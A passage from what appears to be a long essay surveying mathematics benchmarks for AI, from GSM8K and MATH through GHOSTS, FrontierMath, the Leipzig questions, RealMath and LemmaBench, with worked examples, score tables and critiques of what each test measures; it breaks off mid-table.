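Still, many people now writing about AI and mathematics share Thurston's premise. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, says that we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding as well as for true statements. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a computer producing a valid but unreadable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. That proof would have settled the question, but mathematicians would still have lacked nearly all the ideas that made the real proof matter. Neither GSM8K nor MATH measures whether a model's solution helps anyone understand the mathematics, and it is hard to see how checking a final answer could measure this.

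### The 2025 olympiad results

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO by solving five of the six problems with full proofs, which people graded. This met several objections to MATH, since the problems were new and difficult and required proofs. Many mathematicians were impressed but said that solving IMO problems wasn't research.

Riehl said that a frontier problem can take nine years, rather than the nine hours of the exam. When she used models, they tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge. Every model she had asked wrongly applied the same fact about ordinary categories to the infinite-dimensional ones she studies.

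Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, called the result "obviously immensely impressive" and noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed likely obstacles, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said some of them might soon be overcome. Litt was right that the contest differed from research, but this alone doesn't show how long AI would take to progress from contest problems to research.

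Some also doubted how much the contest had measured. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. *IMO 2025* (2025), a post by a volunteer at the contest, adds that the exam, which has only six problems, varies too much from year to year to compare 2025 models fairly with those from 2024.

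Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". This is good evidence that the contest doesn't test what researchers do. But IMO medallists become research mathematicians unusually often, as Buzzard did, so his medal was a decent predictor of his career even though it didn't mean he could already do research.

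### What Frieder and colleagues proposed

They mainly proposed turning workflows into data. For the differential equation, one entry would contain the equation, the energy, its rate of change, the bound on that rate and the final inequality, with text connecting them. Software can generate the formulas, so a model could train on many such entries and learn to pass the routine steps to a computer algebra system.

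Other workflows are harder to capture because mathematicians rarely write them down. Frieder and colleagues suggested transcribing lectures, seminars and panel discussions. They also considered recording conversations at conferences, but recognised that participants would have to become much more willing to accept this. They also mentioned Gowers's videos of himself thinking aloud while solving competition problems.

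They also wanted datasets of "motivated proofs", which make clear where each step comes from, an idea from the mathematician George Pólya in 1949. One of their examples is the claim that if a nonzero quantity x becomes zero when multiplied by itself enough times, then 1 + x always has an inverse, something that multiplies with it to give 1. Such an x exists on a clock with eight hours, where 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is the same as 0.

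An ordinary textbook proof that 1 + x has an inverse when x³ = 0 gives the inverse as 1 − x + x² and checks it by multiplying. For example, x = 2 satisfies x³ = 0 on an eight-hour clock, where 8 counts as 0. Then 1 + x is 3, the formula gives 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, and 3 × 3 = 9, which is 1 on that clock. The proof is correct, but it doesn't explain how anyone thought of the formula.

In a motivated proof, we start without knowing the inverse of 1 + x. We can build it only from 1 and x, so it should look like a + bx + cx². Multiplying this by 1 + x gives a + (a + b)x + (b + c)x² + cx³, and the last term vanishes because x³ = 0. For the result to be 1, we need a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1. We get the formula without guessing, and the reader could now find similar ones.

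Frieder and colleagues hoped that asking for motivated proofs would make it harder for a model to rely on memory, because most published proofs aren't motivated. They tried this on five elementary results with o1-preview and Llama 3.2 90B, an open model from Meta. Both models often produced what the researchers call pseudo-motivation, a sentence or two of justification that only hides the unexplained step. Llama once derived the right set for a famous theorem of Cantor's from two contradictory statements.

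Frieder and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise a motivated proof. Judging one proof at a time, o1-preview was right in 52 of 54 attempts and Llama in 33. Llama accepted nearly everything and did worst on failed machine attempts at motivated proofs, approving 12 of 15. These were probably long and chatty, as motivated proofs tend to be. When the models had to pick the motivated proof from a pair, Llama got 37 of 48 right and o1-preview 43. Frieder and colleagues stress that the trial was preliminary, but it suggests that a strong model could do this marking, at least for short proofs, and that a weak one would reward padding.

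The last proposal was a questionnaire for people who publish mathematical datasets. Its questions include whether a dataset contains only finished results or also intermediate steps, whether any proofs are motivated and who confirmed it, and how abstract and ingenious the problems are. Others cover who decided on the difficulty ratings and how many people checked the answers. The GSM8K and MATH teams could have filled in most of it easily, and had already published many of the answers. An entry such as "finished solutions to high school competition problems" might have discouraged some readers from treating a MATH score as a sign of research ability, though I doubt it would have kept many press releases from doing so.

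Benchmarks also influence what developers work on. In the talk *AIMO Remarks*, Frieder (2025) reported that open-source models were quickly catching up with proprietary ones where researchers agreed on the right benchmark tasks. Researchers had not agreed on those tasks for much of the field beyond olympiad-style problems.

### GHOSTS, an early attempt

Some of the same researchers had already built a dataset closer to what they were asking for. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), by Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, introduced GHOSTS, a set of 709 prompts meant to imitate the ways a professional mathematician might use a language model. The name is an acronym of its six parts.

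| Part | Prompts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Supplying a missing piece of a proof |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Exercises from a competition training book |
| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Finding integrals |
| MATH | 138 | A sample from the MATH dataset |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | Stating definitions, naming an object from its description, outlining well-known proofs |

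Experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 and coded its errors by type. A 1 meant that the answer missed the question completely, and a 2 that the model had at least understood it. One prompt asked for a proof that if two sets A and B are compact (in the plane, this means closed and bounded), then so is the set of all sums of a point from A and a point from B. ChatGPT replied that this was false and offered as a counterexample two line segments whose sums fill a square. The square is compact, so the example does not refute the statement, and the answer got a 2.

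The team rated two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 on the whole set, and GPT-4 on a subset of 170 prompts chosen to be representative. The two ChatGPT versions averaged 3.20 and 3.29, and GPT-4 averaged 4.15; the pass mark was 3.5. ChatGPT did best at stating facts and filling gaps, and worst at graduate-level proofs, olympiad problems and harder integrals. GPT-4 passed every part except the olympiad problems and one chapter of the functional analysis book. The team concluded that the models were most useful as search engines for people who knew enough to spot a wrong answer, and noted that they almost never expressed doubt.

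These results are too old to describe current models. The design has aged better because it covers more of the job than GSM8K and MATH do, though it leaves out conversation, unsolved problems and judgement about what to work on. It didn't become a standard test, probably because it takes so much expert work. According to the preprint *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), writing the prompts and producing the 1,636 ratings took several hundred hours of work by people with graduate training, which rules out crowdsourcing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GHOSTS* page still marks the dataset as unsaturated, but it has ratings for only three systems, apparently the same three.

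### Does different content make the scores useless?

Frieder and colleagues make a strong case that GSM8K and MATH have low content validity. The tasks in these datasets resemble a small part of one of the six types of question, and mathematicians probably need more help elsewhere. This is true no matter how well models score.

The scores may still predict something. GHOSTS offers a little evidence, because the same experts rated the same models on MATH problems and on everything else. The earlier version of ChatGPT got full marks on 29% of its MATH problems, and GPT-4 on 70% of the 40 it attempted. GPT-4 was also much better overall, so the MATH problems alone would have identified the better assistant. But the comparison was very easy, because GPT-4 was plainly a generation ahead.

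The two versions of ChatGPT had nearly the same average rating, but on the GPT-4 subset, when one version's answer to a prompt was rated 4, the other's answer was also rated 4 less than half the time. The version would therefore have mattered to a mathematician with a particular question, and she couldn't have chosen between them from the averages.

Judging by the energy argument, a low MATH score could be more informative than a high one. Anyone carrying out that workflow needs to expand brackets, cancel terms and handle an inequality, which are roughly the skills that MATH tests. A model that regularly gets these wrong will be of little help unless it uses other software for the algebra. Getting them right doesn't show whether the model would also find the step of subtracting 2 ln y.

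## FrontierMath: harder problems with answers a computer can check

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, a month before Frieder and colleagues called GSM8K and MATH largely irrelevant to mathematical practice. Its problems are far harder and more abstract than MATH's, which addresses one of the group's complaints, but a program still checks only the final answer. FrontierMath is therefore a good way to test whether the older datasets were irrelevant mainly because they were too easy.

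Leading models scored above 90% on earlier maths tests, but when FrontierMath launched, models such as o1-preview and GPT-4o solved less than 2% of its problems, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*.

### Four tiers

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first 300 problems, all of them original and unpublished. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), describes the difficulty levels as follows.

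| Tier | Level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, with more advanced tools allowed |
| 2 | Advanced graduate study |
| 3 | Exploratory research questions of the kind an early doctoral student meets |
| 4 | Small research projects by professors and postdocs |

Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist who saw some of the research-level problems, guessed that AI might be unable to solve the Tier 3 problems for several years. Epoch added the 50 problems of Tier 4 in July 2025, when reasoning models were already making progress on the first three tiers. Each Tier 4 author typically spent several weeks on a short research project in their own field and then condensed the result into one question whose answer a program could check.

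A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 problems can take weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These times are far longer than the 100 minutes quoted earlier for an IMO problem, and the longest problems approach the scale of a small research task.

Epoch has published twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private, so the private ones are better protected from contamination than MATH's public test problems. The model can run Python code while it works, then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an exact algebraic expression. The instructions ask the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect its score.

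### What a published sample demands

One of the public problems, from number theory, is about the order of a number modulo a prime p. At the launch, eWeek used it as an example of a problem that takes experts hours. The order of 2 is the smallest number of 2s whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For p = 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 1, so 2 has order 3. The powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so 3 has order 6. For p = 11, 2 has the larger order, 10, while 3 has order 5.

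Some technical definitions aside, the solver has to find the share of all primes for which 2 has the larger order, and give its first six decimal places as a whole number. The answer is 367707.

1. The order of a number modulo p always divides p − 1. So split p − 1 into powers of primes and ask, for each of those primes, how much of its power survives in the order of 2 and how much in the order of 3.
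2. Work out how often each outcome occurs as p runs through all the primes. This takes a theorem from graduate-level number theory.
3. Notice that the outcomes are not independent. Whether 3 has a square root modulo p depends on the remainder when p is divided by 12, and this links the factor 2 of p − 1 to the factor 3. Someone who misses the link gets about 0.365 instead of 0.3677.
4. Add up the combinations in which 2 wins, to six decimal places, with a program.

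The answer needs six decimal places so that a model can't skip the theory and estimate the share by counting primes. If primes behave roughly like random draws, counting the first million gives the share only to within about 0.0005. Getting the last digit right would take hundreds of billions of primes, and a model's Python calls can run for at most 30 seconds each. At this precision, the mistake in step 3 also produces a detectably wrong answer.

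The answer check doesn't catch every gap in reasoning. A solver who finds the right formula by a plausible argument gets full marks, even without knowing why the theorem in step 2 applies.

The published statement of this problem contained a nonsensical formula for about four months. The mathematician who noticed, a former IMO silver medallist, wrote in the 2025 post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that finding the error took five minutes, which suggested that few people had looked closely at the samples. The problem's author fixed the formula and replied that models had apparently interpreted the problem as intended anyway.

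### How the format shapes the questions

Most research results are general statements with proofs, and a program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary mathematical language. So the question writer has to find a number, polynomial or formula that follows from the result and is hard to work out without it.

One short question in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, the collection of 100 questions by 49 mathematicians, asks how many orderings of the numbers 1 to 20 avoid two patterns, 1324 and 2314, and have exactly 30 inversions. An inversion is a pair in which the larger number comes first. An ordering avoids 1324 if it contains no four numbers that run, from left to right, smallest, third smallest, second smallest, largest. The pattern 2314 works the same way.

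There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings of 20 numbers, too many to list. A researcher in this field would want a formula for every size and every number of inversions, with a proof and preferably an explanation of why the formula looks as it does. The question asks for only one value, so a solver could prove the general formula and substitute 20 and 30, write an efficient counting program, or extrapolate a pattern from small cases. All three methods earn the same mark if the number is right, although extrapolating can give a wrong answer, such as 32 instead of 31 for the regions of a circle.

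Question writers try to block such shortcuts, with mixed results. The Leipzig rules required answers that nobody could realistically guess in several tries, but some questions turned out to have only a few possible answers. A FrontierMath contributor who commented on the 2025 post wrote that some of the benchmark's problems are much easier to guess than others. Daniel Litt, another contributor, had said that he didn't fully take in the requirement to make problems guess-proof.

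Models have found ways to answer FrontierMath problems without doing all the intended work. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, but their solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a model that used a 2011 preprint to skip the work the problem's author had intended. Finding the preprint is arguably good research practice, but it isn't what the problem was supposed to measure.

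The 2025 post also describes its author's experience helping to choose problems for contests with numerical answers, where it was surprisingly hard to make the problems creative. This may explain why, in early 2025, o3-mini did better on FrontierMath than on proofs. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath with Python, including 28% of Tier 3. But as far as the post's author knew, it couldn't solve a single recent IMO problem, and it did worse on proof problems from Hungarian school competitions than the author had done in ninth grade. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had expected a model with o3's score of 25% to win an IMO gold medal easily.

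Part of the gap came from the setup. Glazer replied that the high-scoring runs used much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get, and that o3-mini used the extra length fairly well to catch its own mistakes. The public model scored 11% in Epoch's own test. The IMO comparison also went out of date quickly, since experimental systems reached the gold-medal standard that July. Still, the people who knew FrontierMath best had not been able to predict from its scores how well a model would write proofs.

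### From under 2% to 97.6%

These are some of the scores on Tier 4. The corrected version dates from June 2026.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8 |
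| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6 |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the four scores on the corrected version. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% fits 40 right answers on the 41 that aren't public.

The two halves of the table are hard to compare because the original problems contained many mistakes. OpenAI noticed more errors than expected during testing, and Epoch had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen the whole set before mathematicians rechecked it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch eventually corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. If the errors made all 19 impossible to get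 right, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

Few people can check a Tier 4 answer, and secrecy meant that even fewer had the chance, whereas anyone with a school education could find the mistakes in GSM8K. The errors also distorted forecasts. In October 2025, when models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once and the best single run had scored 29%, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated the most those models could solve. Some of the problems beyond that ceiling probably seemed out of reach only because their stored answers were wrong.

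In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved Pantone's problem, and he said its solution was quite close to his own. Each Tier 4 problem had now been solved by at least one model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launching it. Epoch had once suggested on its page of samples that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Epoch uses "saturated" in a different sense from the one used for MATH. By the rule of Desai and colleagues, Tier 4 was not saturated, because the best of the five models in OpenAI's table is nearly 10 points above the median, twice the threshold. The tier could still help a mathematician choose between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but a model better than GPT-6 Astra could solve at most one more problem.

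### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI paid for the 300 original problems and owns them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before the November 2024 launch but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. OpenAI then advertised that o3 had scored 25.2% when the previous best was 2%. Epoch updated its paper to name OpenAI as a backer but didn't explain that OpenAI could see the problems and most of the solutions.

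A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the arrangement to wide attention. According to the post, most contributors had believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch confirmed the post's main points and conceded that nothing in the agreement had prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was funding the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted to mistakes.

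Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It also withheld the solutions to some problems from OpenAI so that it could test the company's models on them. Epoch was still finalising this set of problems after OpenAI announced o3, so the set couldn't settle doubts about o3's 25.2% score at the time. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

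Later results allow a rough check on whether OpenAI trained on the solutions it had. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 (50%). GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, both models should have done better on the 28. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did slightly better where OpenAI had the solutions, 52% against 42%, but Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

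This is reasonable evidence against memorised answers, at least in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved nearly all the withheld ones as well. OpenAI could still have benefited by choosing training methods that raised its score. No other company had that option with FrontierMath, and comparing right answers on the two sets wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

### What Grok 4's score left out

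In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch AI to study its model Grok 4, and Epoch kept control of the text. Grok 4 scored 12% and 14% in two runs on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, ahead of every other model Epoch had run except o4-mini. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* looks at how the model got its answers, mostly on competition problems.

Epoch found that Grok 4, like other models of the time, tended to "grind out" answers by calculation. In one AIME problem, the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° about the origin, and the task is to find where the new curve meets the old one in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4 derived the rotated curve's equation, substituted one equation into the other, and solved the resulting degree-four equation.

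A person might notice that the parabola is symmetric about the vertical axis, so this rotation has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. Points on that line don't move under the reflection, so the curves meet where the line crosses the original parabola. That gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0, which a school student can solve. Both methods are correct, and on harder problems the difference in length can be much larger.

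Epoch also found that the model relied on background knowledge. Its best attempt at one hard olympiad problem used an established type of graph that contestants probably hadn't heard of, and Epoch thought the progress came more from this knowledge than from new ideas.

A model can give the right final answer without a valid solution. The clearest example is an IMO problem about a snail that must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, no column holds more than one, and the snail starts again whenever it meets a monster. The smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing is three. Epoch ran the problem ten times with Grok 4, which never found a valid strategy but several times gave the right number. Its plan was to use two attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then zigzag between them, which fails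 if the monsters are diagonal neighbours. A program that checked only the number would have marked those answers correct.

Epoch also hired two mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to use Grok 4 on research mathematics. They judged its proofs inadequate for research, and Naskręcki warned that it could write convincing but wrong proofs. But they were very impressed by its literature searches. Panova said it retrieved obscure formulas that experts might not know, then miscalculated the answer. Such an attempt would score zero on FrontierMath, though a mathematician could find the formulas useful and redo the calculation. Epoch's setup also gave the model no web search at the time, so the 12% and 14% scores did not measure the ability these two mathematicians valued most.

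These findings are over a year old. Pantone's comment suggests that, on at least one problem, GPT-6 Astra no longer just used calculation to avoid the mathematics.

### Benchmarks in Leipzig

The Leipzig project used the same format and tried to make the questions as hard as it allowed. Most of the work happened at a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in May 2026. Contributors based their questions on published research but drew on material that wouldn't fit in a paper, such as a lengthy example. Five leading models then attempted each question, and the project accepted it only if at most three got it right.

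In the first round, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 of the 100 questions with one attempt at each, and every model failed on 41. After GPT-5.5 and two other models had 20 attempts at each question, 16 remained unsolved. Models with longer thinking times reduced that number to two by early June. In September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91 questions with one attempt at each, and only one question remained that no model had solved.

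From these scores, the organisers concluded that exercise-style questions have reached their limit for the best models. This happened within months of the workshop, even though the group had screened its questions against leading models.

The rise from 44 to 91 overstates how much the models improved. The organisers switched off web search and code execution for the single attempts in May but allowed both in September. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with search but no code, and 90 with both and a higher effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, and some of the papers behind them had probably appeared since then. The organisers expect later models to score higher for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

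The models were also inconsistent in ways a single score doesn't show. Over 20 attempts, GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once but only 27 every time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once and only one every time. A mathematician working on her own question usually has no answer to check against, so she can't simply pick out a correct attempt from the 20.

The scores don't measure the models' help in checking the questions. After the workshop, language models reviewed the submissions and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, which led to 12 revisions and the removal of three questions. Authors later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Checking other people's mathematics is one of the six kinds of work that Frieder and colleagues wanted datasets to cover, and here it was a by-product of testing something else.

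### What a nearly perfect score leaves open

High scores on these tests answer part of the 2024 complaint. The questions involve objects that take years of study to understand, and a model that gets 40 out of 41 on Tier 4 can do long, specialised chains of work that few people could follow. Mathematicians often need the value of something in a particular case, and such a model can probably find it, whereas MATH scores were never good evidence that a model could.

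The harder questions still leave out most of the parts of research that MATH leaves out. Each has a known answer, and nobody has to read or learn from the solution. Many Leipzig contributors would have preferred to ask about their current research, but the rule against unpublished material got in the way. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but solved only two of the 68 open problems in a separate Epoch set. For those problems, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) required a complete computer-checked proof.

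One reason for the difference may be that Epoch's contributors did part of the research themselves when they made Tier 4. Their weeks of work included finding something true and interesting enough to ask about, and the model receives the question only after that step is done.

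## RealMath and LemmaBench: test questions taken from new papers

FrontierMath's contributors spent weeks on each of the hardest problems, and models had solved nearly all of them within 14 months. Taking questions from new research papers requires much less work. Mathematicians post thousands of papers a month to arXiv, a public website, and most contain previously unpublished results. A team can turn this month's results into a test before any model has trained on them, then replace it with a new one next month.

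The questions also come from real research, since each statement mattered enough to a mathematician to include in a paper. A test built from them should therefore have better content validity than MATH. How much better depends on which statements become questions and how they are changed in the process.

### Theorems with one answer

In *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how useful models might be to working mathematicians. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the GSM1k study.) They illustrate their method with 4,000 mathematics papers from May to September 2022.

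1. They downloaded the papers' source files, 3,922 of which were usable.
2. They extracted every theorem, 14,747 in all.
3. OpenAI's o3-mini picked out the theorems that state a single exact answer, which left 407.
4. A model rewrote these as questions with answers and produced 401 pairs.
5. A model threw out questions that were easy to guess or whose answer appeared earlier in the paper, since introductions often announce the main result. This left 280.

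Fewer than one theorem in fifty became a question, and step 3 removed most of the rest. A theorem qualifies if it gives an exact formula, counts something or identifies the only value for which something holds. Inequalities don't qualify, because a model might reply with a weaker bound that is also true. Theorems whose whole difficulty lies in the proof don't qualify either.

These rules would exclude the energy argument described earlier, which ends in a bound. People who study partial differential equations routinely prove bounds, but only about 1% of the 2022 questions came from that field. About 29% came from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, where theorems often end in a formula.

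One question is about Peisert graphs, which are networks of q points built from finite number systems. The task is to count the sets of three points that have a line between every pair. The stored answer is q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48, and someone who knows how regular these networks are can find it quickly.

1. Each point has lines to exactly half of the others, so there are q(q − 1)/4 lines.
2. The two ends of any line have exactly (q − 5)/4 neighbours in common, and each common neighbour completes a triangle.
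3. Multiplying these numbers counts every triangle three times, once for each side, so divide by 3.

Nine points give 18 lines, and each line belongs to one triangle, so there are six triangles. The result comes from a real paper, but this part of it is routine for a specialist. Zhang and colleagues see that as an advantage, arguing that most research mathematics isn't designed to be as hard as possible, so a test of usefulness shouldn't be either.

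### What the RealMath scores show

Along with each question from a paper, the model received everything in the paper before the theorem. GPT-4o then compared the model's answer with the stored one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models.

| Model | Mathematics papers (633 questions) | Computer science papers (111) | Stack Exchange (542) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.1 | 44.1 | 70.7 |
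| o4-mini | 43.4 | 42.3 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 31.5 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.5 | 25.2 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 7.2 | 40.8 |

The questions in the last column come from Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where people ask for help with math. More than half of them are tagged "integration", so the 70% is mainly a calculus score.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best models might already be valuable assistants. However, the average scores don't show how much accuracy varied with difficulty. On the mathematics papers, o3 answered 97.5% of the questions that most of four older models could answer, but only 27.9% of those that none of the four could. Mathematicians are more likely to need help with the harder questions.

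The text of the papers also helped the models a lot. On the computer science questions, o4-mini's score fell from 42.3% to 21.6% when it saw the question without the preceding text. Sometimes it lacked the definitions of symbols, and in other cases it lacked earlier results that led up to the theorem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored less than a point apart on Vals AI's MATH questions, but o3 scored almost 17 points higher on *RealMath*'s questions from mathematics papers, far more than chance would explain. *RealMath* includes no MATH scores, so the two sets of results may come from different versions of the models.

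### A missing word

Automatic rewriting can change the mathematics. *RealMath* introduces its method with a theorem from Archer, Geary and Laudone's *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations* (2024), which counts the orderings of the numbers 1 to n that meet three conditions:

- No three numbers increase from left to right.
- The first and last numbers add up to n + 1, as do the second and second-to-last, and so on.
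- The ordering is "shallow", which means that its numbers are as close to their usual places as its inversions, and the number of swaps needed to sort it, allow.

When n is even, n²/4 + 1 orderings meet all three conditions. The model's question leaves out the word "shallow" but keeps the same answer.

For n = 4, the formula gives 5, but six orderings meet the first two conditions: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. The extra one is 3412, whose numbers are a total of eight places from their sorted positions, while the minimum for its inversions and swaps is six. The error grows quickly with n. *Restricted centrosymmetric permutations* (Barnabei, Bonetti and Silimbani, 2008) proves a formula for the count without the third condition, which gives 252 for n = 10, while the stored answer gives 26.

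A model that answered the printed question correctly would therefore get no credit. A model would probably guess the intended question, because the preceding text is about shallow orderings, but the test isn't supposed to measure that skill. Zhang and colleagues read all the questions from papers and removed about 6% whose answers weren't unique. That check could easily miss this error, since the question still has exactly one right answer.

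### Lemmas and their proofs

A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) ask models to prove lemmas from recent papers. Because the results don't have to end in a formula, they can use much more of each paper. In February 2026 they extracted 677 lemmas from one week's papers and kept 358.

Lemmas are hard to use as test questions mainly because they rarely make sense on their own. One example reads, in full, "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." The paper it comes from defines the terms elsewhere. F is a function of positive numbers, "reciprocal" means that F(x) = F(1/x), G(t) is F(e<sup>t</sup>), and H(t) is G(t) + 1. With these definitions, the proof takes one line. G(−t) = F(1/e<sup>t</sup>) = F(e<sup>t</sup>) = G(t), so G is even, and adding 1 doesn't change that.

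To recover such definitions, a model reads everything in the paper before the lemma and lists what a reader needs to know. A model then checks whether the lemma is now self-contained. Using only the paragraphs that seemed relevant for the first step cut the text by a factor of five to ten. But when GPT-5 did both steps, it approved 49.4% of the lemmas with this shorter text, compared with 78.5% with all the preceding text.

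Mathematicians checked the approved lemmas and agreed that between 75.5% and 96.5% were self-contained, depending on the models and the method. The 96.5% figure, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks too high. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 rechecked 254 lemmas that Gemini had extracted and approved, and people then checked GPT-5's verdicts. By that count, only 200 (79%) were self-contained. The team switched to GPT-5, which was stricter.

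### One lemma from paper to verdict

One lemma from the February round is about two systems that respond to the same set of moves. For example, the moves could be passing hours, and the systems could be a 12-hour dial and a dial that starts again every three hours. Whenever the 12-hour dial returns to its starting point, so does the three-hour dial, so anyone who can read the first dial can work out what the second one shows. This doesn't work in reverse, because the three-hour dial returns to its start while the 12-hour dial is still at three o'clock.

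The lemma extends this to a broad class of systems. A continuous rule for reading the second system off the first exists exactly when, however close we want the second to return to its starting point, it does so whenever the first returns close enough to its own. The pipeline supplied definitions of the systems, the moves and "close", and GPT-5 wrote a proof. The proof of the harder direction went as follows.

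1. Match the place that the first system reaches after any move with the place that the second reaches after the same move.
2. Check that this is consistent. If two moves take the first system to the same place, then doing one and undoing the other returns it to its start. The second system must then return to its start too, so both moves also take it to a single place.
3. Show that the rule matches nearby places with nearby places.
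4. Extend the rule to the whole of the first system, since the moves bring it arbitrarily close to every point.
5. Check that the rule reaches every point of the second system.

In step 3, GPT-5 considered all the points within a certain distance of the second system's start, and added that any two of them are within that distance of each other. This is false, because two points on opposite sides of the start could be almost twice that distance apart. But the proof never uses this claim.

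Three models then judged the proof one step at a time. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted every step. GPT-5 rejected step 3 of its own proof, even though it judged that the main argument was correct and that the false remark was not used later. Under the step-by-step rule, a proof fails if any step is wrong. A journal referee would probably have asked the author to delete the remark.

LemmaBench's main scores instead come from a single verdict on the whole proof, a more lenient standard. With GPT-5 as judge, 29.6% of GPT-5's February proofs passed under the whole-proof rule and 15% passed under the step-by-step rule.

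### Scores that depend on the judge

These are the scores of the best model in each round, with one attempt per lemma. Each model judged its own proofs. In the later rounds, other models judged them too, and each model was the strictest judge of its own proofs.

| Date of the papers | Lemmas tested | Prover and judge | Proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3 |
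| February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6 |
| April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8 |

Peyronnet and colleagues treat the rise as evidence of very fast progress, and their abstract gives a starting point of 10–15%. But the first two rows are for the same model, so unless OpenAI improved GPT-5 in the meantime, much of the first jump must come from changes in the lemmas or the judging. From February, the team also removed lemmas that cite earlier work, which should have made the test harder, if anything.

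In April they had three models judge every proof. The table gives the percentage of proofs that each judge accepted.

| Prover | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 as judge | DeepSeek R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
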